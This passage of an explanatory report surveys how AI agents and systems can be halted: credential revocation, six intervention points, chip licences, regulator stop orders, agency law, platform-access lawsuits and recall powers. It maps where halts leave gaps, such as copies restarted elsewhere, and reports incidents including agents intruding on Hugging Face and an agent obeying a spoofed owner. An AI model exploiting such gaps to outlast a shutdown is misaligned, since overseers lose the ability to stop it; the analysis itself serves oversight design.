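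The guarantee depends on having a complete list of the services involved and on each service installing its fence correctly. It does not cover actions on unlisted services or reverse anything a service accepted before its fence was in place. If a service offers neither a fence nor reliable records, the verdict for the whole task is indeterminate. That would probably happen often with an AI agent that moves freely among ordinary websites.

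Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 scenarios on a local system and got the expected result in each. An action already scheduled still went through in both runs where the system only acknowledged the cancellation, and in the one run where it retired the authorisation centrally but installed no fence. In the two runs with both measures, the fence blocked the action. A separate program checked the records and rejected all 44 that the researchers had deliberately altered. The experiment shows that the fence, rather than the central cancellation, stops the late action. But it involved no outside services, so it does not show that real banks, hotels and software companies would implement fences correctly.

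### Six places to halt an AI agent

Credentials are only one place to intervene. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a system built on an AI agent, and different companies usually control them.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Stops new output | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts access to a tool | Attempts through another tool or route |
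| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | Shuts the program down | A new copy started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | Stops the model answering requests | The program and the tool calls already made |
| The computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds the processors | Chips already acquired, if the only control is on exports |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Shuts the equipment down | Effects on outside systems, possibly with the logs lost |

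Cancelling an AI agent's tokens halts it at the second of these places. A model provider can also cancel the key that a deployer uses to reach the model, but a tool call the program has already made may still finish. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a place that Perez's list omits, the channel OpenAI's AI agents were using to communicate with each other.

A service that an AI system connects to can also protect itself by refusing calls on its own evidence, without waiting for whoever issued the credential. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents four days later. But Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems.

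Perez found no law in force that provides for halting a system at several places at once, and none that covers a deployment's servers, chips or power supply. Two American proposals would reach further than existing law, but neither specifies an order of steps. The order matters because cutting the power first may destroy records investigators need. A sensible sequence would usually start with blocking the AI agent's access to outside services, since that prevents further harm and leaves the logs intact. The company could then save the logs, stop the program and cut off the model, cutting the power only as a last resort.

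None of these halts recalls an email or reverses a completed payment. Those effects are already in other people's systems, and the user may remain legally bound by them even after the credential is gone. Perez therefore proposes a compulsory delay before some actions become final. If an AI agent makes one payment a minute, the bank holds each for an hour, and the owner notices a fault after 40 minutes, the bank can still cancel all 40. However, the bank has to link revocation to cancellation, because revoking the token does not by itself cancel payments the bank has already accepted. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

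### Permission that lapses unless somebody renews it

If an AI agent's permission has an expiry date, as the CPUC's carrier permits do, the agent stops unless somebody renews the permission, instead of running until somebody revokes it. This helps when a company has gone out of business, lost track of an agent or refused to act, because nobody has to find the agent to stop it.

A program that holds a long-lived refresh token will keep renewing its short-lived access tokens until somebody intervenes, so their short lifetime limits only how long access continues after revocation. Access ends by default only when renewal requires a new decision by someone other than the AI agent. For example, a company could require an employee to confirm every Monday that an AI agent still needs access to the company's payment system.

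Researchers have proposed doing the same with the chips that run AI models. Perez describes a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for "operating licenses", under which a security module would stop the chip from working unless its licence key was periodically renewed. A 2025 proposal by James Petrie and Aarne would use the chip's built-in software to require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Export controls limit who can acquire a chip, but withholding such a licence could stop one that its owner has had for years. No law that Perez surveyed requires these licences.

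Choosing a lifetime is as difficult for chip licences as it is for tokens. If a licence lasts 30 days and the regulator decides on a random day not to renew it, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. That is too slow to stop an AI agent that is already breaking into a computer network. Daily licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a licensing system outage of more than a day would shut down every chip that depended on the system, including chips running hospital software.

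Chip licences are also imprecise. One chip may serve many customers, and if a licence controls only whether the chip runs, refusing to renew it to stop a dangerous AI agent would also stop other work on the chip, such as a company's payroll. Refusing renewal makes more sense against a data centre that has defied other orders than against a single faulty AI agent whose operator can cancel its tokens.

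Expiry also gives a great deal of power to whoever renews. The holder of a permit can challenge a regulator's decision to revoke it, but a regulator can achieve the same result by doing nothing and letting a licence lapse. The law should therefore treat a refusal to renew as a revocation and require reasons for it. A manufacturer that controls renewal could threaten to refuse it in a commercial dispute with a customer. Governments that buy foreign chips for hospitals or defence would be especially reluctant to accept that dependence.

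The power is of little use if renewal becomes automatic. Perez notes that the scheme depends on who decides and on what evidence. A regulator that renews 50,000 licences every month without checking how the owners use the chips creates a large new risk of outages and learns almost nothing. It would do better to tie renewal to a specific condition, such as a recent test result or access for inspectors.

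### How a regulator can order a cut-off

A regulator usually cannot log in to the system that issues an AI agent's tokens, but it does not need to if the law lets it order the company running that system to act. Under California's AI Transparency Act, in operation since August 2, 2026, an AI provider must revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to include required disclosures about where content came from. The customer must then stop using the system, and the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce this.

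Legal deadlines can matter far more than token lifetimes. An AI agent making two calls a second could make 691,200 calls before a 96-hour deadline, but at most 7,200 before a newly issued one-hour token expired. Ninety-six hours may be reasonable for missing labels on AI-generated pictures, but it would be far too long for an AI agent that is emptying bank accounts.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is aimed at emergencies. Congress had not passed it by early October. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a defined incident. The orders would go to the companies that operate the technology, not to a separate cloud company that hosts the AI agent's program.

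Perez would close that gap with emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that carry AI agents' requests to their tools. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the regulator showed again that it was necessary. Voluntary cooperation is a fragile substitute. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, but nobody could force a participant to act because it was free to leave.

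A company that receives an urgent stop order has to check who sent it and whether the sender has the right to demand that particular interruption. The AI agent should have no part in either check. A false stop order can do damage. Perez describes a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

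Computer security has a partial model for such commands. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a way for an outside party, such as an employer's login provider or a security tool, to order a service to revoke all of one user's tokens. The sender would normally sign the order cryptographically. The signed message names its one intended server, expires after a recommended five minutes and carries a unique number, so that nobody can copy and reuse it. The receiving server must cancel the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. The proposal was a draft technical standard, and its February version expired on August 29, 2026.

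It would be a mistake, as a general arrangement, for a regulator to hold a signing key that every major service recognised, though this is possible in principle. Anyone who stole the key could lock large numbers of people out of their accounts. The draft identifies a user rather than an AI agent, so an order against one agent would log its owner out everywhere. The regulator would also have to know which account to name, which might require a register of AI agents.

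It would be safer for the regulator to send its order to a designated officer at the company, who confirms it through a contact agreed in advance and then uses the company's own controls. This might take an extra half hour, enough time for 3,600 more calls in the earlier example. If an emergency requires a faster method, the regulator's key should work only for revocation and only for a short list of high-risk systems.

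The regulator also needs to know that the cut-off has worked. Under Parecki's draft, a success reply means only that revocation has begun, and a later notice of completion is optional. Perez found nothing in the EU's AI Act that requires anyone to confirm that a halted system has stopped running. An order should therefore require the company to report when it cancelled each credential, which jobs were still in the queue and when each connected service last accepted a call. The connected services should supply the times of those last calls themselves, because their records can include calls that the company's system missed.

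## Ending delegated authority: agency law and access to platforms

A firm may still be legally required to pay for orders an AI agent places after the firm has revoked its authority. The opposite problem arises when a user wants an AI agent to keep acting but a website refuses to deal with it.

### When an agent's authority ends

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US agency law in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which courts often follow. The Restatement describes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the agent may act for the principal.

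Section 3.06 lists the events that end actual authority, and sections 3.07 to 3.10 give the details. These events include death, loss of legal capacity, an agreed end date, and a change of circumstances from which the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer consent. Under section 3.10, the principal can revoke actual authority at any time, even after promising not to, but may owe damages for breaking the promise. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's collateral.

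Section 3.11 protects third parties. Ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

### An order placed after noon

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has ordered parts from the same supplier every week for two years, and the firm has always paid. At noon the firm tells her that she may no longer buy on its behalf. At 12:05 she orders $20,000 of parts. Nobody has told the supplier about the change, and it accepts the order at 12:10.

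Her actual authority ended at noon. But two years of paid orders gave the supplier good reason to think she could still buy for the firm, so the firm probably has to pay. It can then try to recover its loss from her. It is sensible for the firm to bear this risk, since it could have warned the supplier with one phone call.

If she had sent the order at 11:55, the supplier would not need to rely on apparent authority, because the order would be an offer she had authority to make. Dismissing her would not withdraw it, so the firm would have to tell the supplier before 12:10 that the order was cancelled.

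A few changes to the facts alter the likely result for the order placed at 12:05.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| At 12:02 the firm emails the address that the supplier uses for such notices | The firm does not have to pay, because the supplier has notice |
| The firm sends that email, but the supply contract gives the supplier an hour to act on notices | The firm has to pay for orders that the supplier accepts before 1:02 |
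| The contract requires two signatures on orders above $10,000 | The firm does not have to pay, because one signature was plainly not enough |
| The contract requires the supplier to check an online list of authorised buyers, and the supplier does not | The firm probably does not have to pay |
| The supplier checks, and the list still names the agent | The firm has to pay, because the list is its own statement that she may buy |

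A status check therefore helps the firm only if the firm keeps the list current. The contract should also say how long the supplier may rely on a reply. If the limit is 15 minutes, a check at 11:58 covers the acceptance at 12:10, but if it is five minutes, the supplier has to check again.

### When the buyer is a program

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A program cannot legally be an agent. The rules on actual authority do not fit it because they depend on an agent's reasonable belief about what the principal wants, and a program has no such belief. Telling an AI agent that its authority has ended therefore has no legal effect by itself. If the program keeps ordering from a firm's account, the supplier can treat the orders as the firm's.

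The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two "electronic agents", or programs that act without human review, to form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act also prevents a contract from being denied legal effect merely because a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither Act specifies when a program's actions stop being attributable to a user who has tried to switch it off.

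A court would probably apply much the same test as it would for a human buyer, asking whether the firm's conduct gave the supplier good reason to treat the order as genuine. Unlike with a human buyer, the firm cannot recover its loss from the program. It can only claim against the software's vendor, whose contract may limit what the vendor has to pay. The firm is also unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

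Agency law applies in full when a firm hires another company to buy for it and that company uses AI, because the company is a legal person and can be an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a California federal court let a claim proceed on the theory that the vendor of an AI hiring tool had acted as an employer's agent. The purchasing company's actual authority ends once it has notice that the firm has revoked it, even if its software keeps ordering.

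### Sending revocations to counterparties

Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a registry that links each AI agent to a legal person. Machine-readable legal instruments would set the limits of the agent's authority, and software would check them each time it acted. Revocation, which they call "the legal kill switch", would end that authority.

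Such a system could send each revocation straight to the businesses that deal with the AI agent. This would be its greatest legal benefit, because a supplier that has received the message can no longer reasonably believe the agent still has authority. Suppose an agent keeps placing one $500 order a minute after its authority is revoked, spread evenly among 200 suppliers. If staff phone the suppliers one by one at two minutes a call, suppliers they have not yet reached will receive about 200 orders, worth $100,000. An automatic message that reached every supplier within a minute would cut that to about one order.

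The message would not reach a supplier that the firm had forgotten or never knew about, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework as one of its limits. Suppliers would also have to verify the sender, since a competitor could otherwise halt a firm's purchasing with a forged revocation. Every recipient of a broadcast would also learn that something had gone wrong. The firm should therefore send revocations to recent counterparties and offer a status check to everyone else.

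Legislators could go further and make an entry in the registry count as notice to the world. There is a precedent in US partnership law. Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, a partnership can file a public statement that a partner has left, and outsiders are deemed to have notice of it 90 days after filing, whether or not they have read it. For AI agents the period would have to be minutes, which is reasonable only if checking the registry is automatic and nearly free. Until then, the rule would make small suppliers bear losses for not checking a database they had never heard of.

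### Facebook, LinkedIn and revoked access

An AI agent that shops or makes bookings for its user often needs to access the user's account on a third-party website. The user may have allowed this without the website's permission. US courts have mostly considered such cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that punishes access to a computer "without authorization" and lets victims sue.

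Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it began a promotion that, with users' consent, used their Facebook accounts to message their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address. Power switched addresses and continued the promotion, which sent more than 60,000 emails in all.

The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, held that Power violated the CFAA only after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. The court drew two rules from earlier cases. First, someone who continues after permission is explicitly revoked can be liable, and using technical tricks or a third party's help does not excuse them. Second, breaking a website's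 terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

The judges compared Power to someone borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend's permission is normally enough, but if the borrower arrives with a shotgun, the bank can bar him, and he then needs the bank's permission too. *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), a legal commentary on the case, argues that the analogy lacks nuance. The analogy also assumes that the bank has a good reason for the ban, whereas the court's rule lets a platform revoke access even when the visitor has merely brought a rival product.

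hiQ Labs copied information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued. The Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) concluded that such copying probably does not count as access without authorization. The court relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court had asked whether a computer's gates were up or down for a particular user. A public page has no gate, so a letter cannot lower one. Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* explains that the court distinguished Power Ventures because Power had entered password-protected accounts.

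hiQ still lost in the end. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction. A platform that cannot use the hacking law may therefore still win under its contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon objected in 2025 and put up a technical barrier on August 19. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) told the company to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to respect Amazon's decisions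 about AI agents in its store. Amazon sued Perplexity days later.

On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found continued access could break the law even though users had given permission. Her finding followed naturally from *Power Ventures*, in which the platform had also sent a letter and put up a block, and the other company got around it. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it took effect.

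On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court called the assistant a tool. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as Ropes & Gray explain. The judges distinguished Power Ventures because the earlier court had focused on authorization and assumed that Power itself had gained access. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals.

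The decision fits the Restatement's view of software as an instrument. It is probably right as a reading of a criminal statute, since courts should resolve real doubt in favour of the accused. But it makes the result depend on how data travels. Perplexity might have lost if it had sent the same clicks to Amazon from its own servers, even though the user would have wanted the same purchase and Amazon would have had the same objections.

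According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court also limited its ruling to the CFAA, a similar California statute and the facts before it. Ropes & Gray note that the court adds in a footnote that Amazon may still restrict access through its terms of service. This moves the risk towards the customer. A shopper who merely breaks the terms should not be liable under the CFAA, following *Power Ventures*, but Amazon could close the account. If the shopper then sent an AI agent back in through somebody else's account, their position would be much closer to that of Power, the defendant in that case.

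Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon amended its complaint on September 21 and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

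In the latest decision, at the start of December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon has not won those claims, because a judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations could support a case. The split between devices is unsurprising after an appeal that depended on how the product worked.

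### Security or a shield against competitors

Amazon can refuse an AI agent that it recognises without going to court. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that customers who used Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking Amazon's terms. The Perplexity ruling does not require Amazon to admit such agents.

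Platforms have good reasons to want that control. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, although Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A store that cannot tell a customer's AI agent from a thief with a stolen password will find fraud harder to detect. Automated visits can also overload a site. Amazon says it bore significant costs tracking and blocking Comet, according to Retail Insight Network. If an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the store may have to handle the refund and a dispute over who authorised the purchase.

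Users and AI companies reply that people who may shop for themselves should be free to choose a tool to do it. The digital-rights group EFF and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in court. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, arguing that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, including Rufus and Buy For Me. The Ninth Circuit gave this side some weight when it wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

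Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which ought to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Muse's user already has an Amazon account and only wants to use it differently. Amazon's demand that AI agents identify themselves is reasonable. Its complaint that they bypass its personalised pages is commercial, and should not count as a security reason for blocking them. But an agent that identifies itself is also the easiest to block, so its maker has a reason to hide it.

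### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a way to reward AI agents that identify themselves. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to have an automated proxy use their account. The user can revoke the delegation at any time. The proxy acts under the user's identity, gets no powers that the user lacks, and may not defeat security controls or ignore limits on how often it can call the site.

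Zhang and Xu compare three regimes. Under platform control, the platform may refuse any AI agent. Under user control, the user may send any AI agent they like. Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an AI agent that meets a verifiable standard for such things as authorisation, security and record-keeping, but may refuse one that fails it.

A simplified version of their economic model shows the difference. Suppose an AI company could spend $60 adapting its product to a store, which would create $100 of value for the company and its users. Once the company has spent the money, a store with a veto could demand half of the $100 for access. The company and its users would be left with $50, less than the $60 cost, so the company would not adapt the product.

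Under user control it does start, because nobody can demand a share. But suppose the product also creates $50 of expected losses from fraud, of which the company would bear only $10, and $20 of security work would prevent them all. The company saves $10 by skipping the work. It and its users then gain $30, other people lose $40, and society is $10 worse off. Certification makes the $20 of security work a condition of guaranteed access. The company and its users still gain $20, and nobody else loses.

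The real values are unknown, and Zhang and Xu present their simulations as illustrations rather than estimates. The answer can also differ by market in their model. User control is more attractive when the AI agent creates most of the value, and platform control is more attractive when an error would mostly hurt other people. An AI agent that buys its user a kettle is a better candidate for protected access than Power's promotion, which sent unsolicited messages to thousands of people.

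The main safeguard against unfair suspension is that a platform may not refuse an AI agent just because it is automated. The platform needs evidence that the agent has failed the standard. Users are protected too, because an agent that keeps acting after its user revokes permission loses its protected access. A platform would also need to be able to block an attack immediately and prove its case afterwards. It should then have to give the user and the AI company its reasons within a day or so, show its logs to the certifier, and restore access once the fault is fixed. Without a deadline, a platform could turn a temporary security block into a permanent ban on a competitor.

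Certification would create a new gatekeeper. Large platforms could press for standards that only large AI companies can afford to meet. A certified AI agent may also behave differently after an update. Certification would still be better than the current situation, in which access can depend on whether a screenshot or a click passes through a particular server.

### When the AI provider ends the service

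The company that supplies the model can also withdraw permission, usually by closing the customer's account. Its terms of service typically allow this for misuse, non-payment or legal risk. Because the supplier is a private company, the customer has no constitutional right to a hearing and must rely on whatever notice or appeal the contract offers.

Providers, like platforms, can use this power against competitors. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI had its own models, but a small firm whose whole product runs on one provider's model could quickly lose its business. Such a firm should negotiate a notice period that applies except in an emergency.

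California sometimes turns the provider's power to end a licence into a duty. Its AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative AI systems that have more than a million monthly users and are open to the public in the state. Their systems must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they create that record details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the time of creation. A provider that licenses its system to another business must require that business, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add these disclosures. If the provider learns that the licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

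A provider that finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday therefore has until 9 a.m. on Friday. The Act has no provision letting the licensee keep the licence by repairing the system, although the provider could presumably grant a new one. A provider that misses the deadline faces a civil penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation. The state can seek an injunction against a licensee that keeps using the system, which matters most when the licensee runs its own copy and the provider cannot switch it off.

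The deadline starts only on discovery, and the Act does not require providers to check on their licensees, so a provider that never looks may never have to give up a paying customer. A penalty of $5,000 a day is also trivial for a company with millions of users. California could fix the first weakness by requiring providers to test a sample of each licensee's output, which would be cheap because the disclosures are meant to be machine-readable.

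If a provider shuts off a firm's model at noon, the firm still has to honour an order that a supplier accepted at 11:59, and it may have lost the program that was tracking the delivery.

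## Recall, market withdrawal and deletion of AI systems

A product regulator can act against an AI system that never needed a licence. Its powers depend on the product being defective or dangerous, so it tells the company to repair the product, stop supplying it or disable it. The company can often repair software remotely while customers keep using it.

### Vehicle recalls by software update

The United States does not approve car models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It must then notify owners, fix the cars free of charge and tell NHTSA each quarter how many it has fixed. If the manufacturer refuses to recall the cars, NHTSA can order it to, but an open recall does not by itself stop anyone from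 driving the car.

Tesla's 2023 recall concerned Autosteer, a feature that helps to steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Tesla needed no deployment permit to sell such a feature in California, so the DMV had no permit to suspend, but NHTSA could still act. In August 2021 it began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. By late 2023 it had tentatively concluded that the feature did too little to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars to settle the matter.

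Tesla planned to start sending out the remedy, a software update, on or shortly after December 12, 2023, a week after deciding on the recall. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver. It left Autosteer available but let the car suspend it for a driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

Tesla had updated 90% of the recalled cars by May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). About 24,000 cars still lacked the update. These figures do not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

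Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows why that difference matters. Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo owned every affected car and had updated all of them before it filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). In November 2026, about a year after the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

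Waymo has also filed recalls before it had a permanent fix. On April 20, 2026, one of its cars, with nobody aboard, drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo changed its operations that day and filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on May 1. As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits on driving and refreshed its maps while engineers worked on the software, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over freeway roadworks.

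TecnoAndroid reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy. The other followed a May 8 collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand and something had briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. Waymo finished the update for the second recall on November 6, six months after the collision but 13 days before it filed the recall.

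None of these recalls took the whole fleet off the road. In November, the cars kept operating normally on city streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Leaving cars in service is sensible when the company can keep them away from the hazard. But the process is weak because the company chooses the remedy and declares it finished. NHTSA could require a staged test, for instance with a school bus, before a company can count a car as repaired.

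### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies similar product rules to AI systems in general. A withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while a recall means that systems deployers already have are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use of the system. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. For example, a bank would have to suspend its use of software for ranking job applicants if it noticed that the software marked down people who had taken parental leave, but other employers may continue to use the software.

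Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can act under Article 79. When the authority finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider still fails to act, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. Once the EU finds such a measure justified, every other member state must restrict the system too.

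Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority can require the company to remove the risk, but the other member states do not have to do the same. Article 83 covers formal failures that persist, such as missing technical documentation, and also allows a recall.

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or a similar way to halt it "in a safe state". The button is for the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use it. The Act does not define a safe state. Stopping is probably harmless for software that ranks applicants, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a patient's records could leave them split between two hospitals.

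The duty to act can also fall on a company that does not run the model. If the bank puts its own name on the software or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the model, but owes the bank only cooperation and reasonable technical access. Perez notes that these duties are meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, not to stop it.

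For general-purpose models, which other companies build into many different products, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also commit to withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

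Not all of these powers are usable yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Articles 14, 20 and 26 are among the postponed provisions, so the Act does not yet oblige the bank to suspend anything.

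Articles 79 to 83 and Article 93 have applied since August 2, 2026, but Article 79 can be used only against breaches of rules already in force, such as the Act's bans on certain uses, and Articles 82 and 83 will have little effect until the high-risk duties begin. For now, Article 93, which gives the Commission power over general-purpose models, is the most useful of these.

### Halt powers in Vietnam, Korea and China

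Vietnam, South Korea and China also have binding rules on halting AI systems or services. The provisions, which Perez reproduces, differ mainly in what triggers them and what has to stop.

| Law | Trigger | Who can demand a halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | The competent state agencies | The AI system |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | The AI system and the service it provides |
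| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A breach found by an investigation | The Minister of Science and ICT | Whatever breaks the Act, which may include the service |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one | The relevant regulators | The service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one | The relevant regulators | The service |

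Vietnam's law, in force since March 1, 2026, is the most complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. State agencies can demand a suspension or recall when necessary, whereas Article 79 of the EU Act requires authorities to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. These powers apply only after something has gone wrong, except for systems already running when the law took effect. Those systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that period the authority can have them suspended if it finds a risk of serious harm. The state can therefore act earlier against old systems than against new ones, which is odd because the new ones may be more capable.

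In Korea, any agency head can request an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular body is responsible for using the power. A company could also delay the shutdown by arguing that it has good cause to refuse. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only to fund research into how to carry it out.

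China's rules grew out of its control over information. A provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. Measures on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on July 15, 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. Of the laws in force that Perez surveyed, only these measures require anything to be preserved when a service stops.

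App stores in China must also remove an offending human-like app. The maximum fine under the 2026 measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. The order to stop the service is a far greater threat to a large company. But the order applies to the service, so the same model could keep running in another product.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has done this when a company built its model from data it should not have collected or used.

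Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had automatically switched on face recognition for most users and had kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum also trained face recognition models on users' photos. The FTC ordered it to destroy the models as well as the photos. Destroying only the photos would have left Everalbum with the models, which were the valuable part. Earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep theirs, and FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the change an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest.

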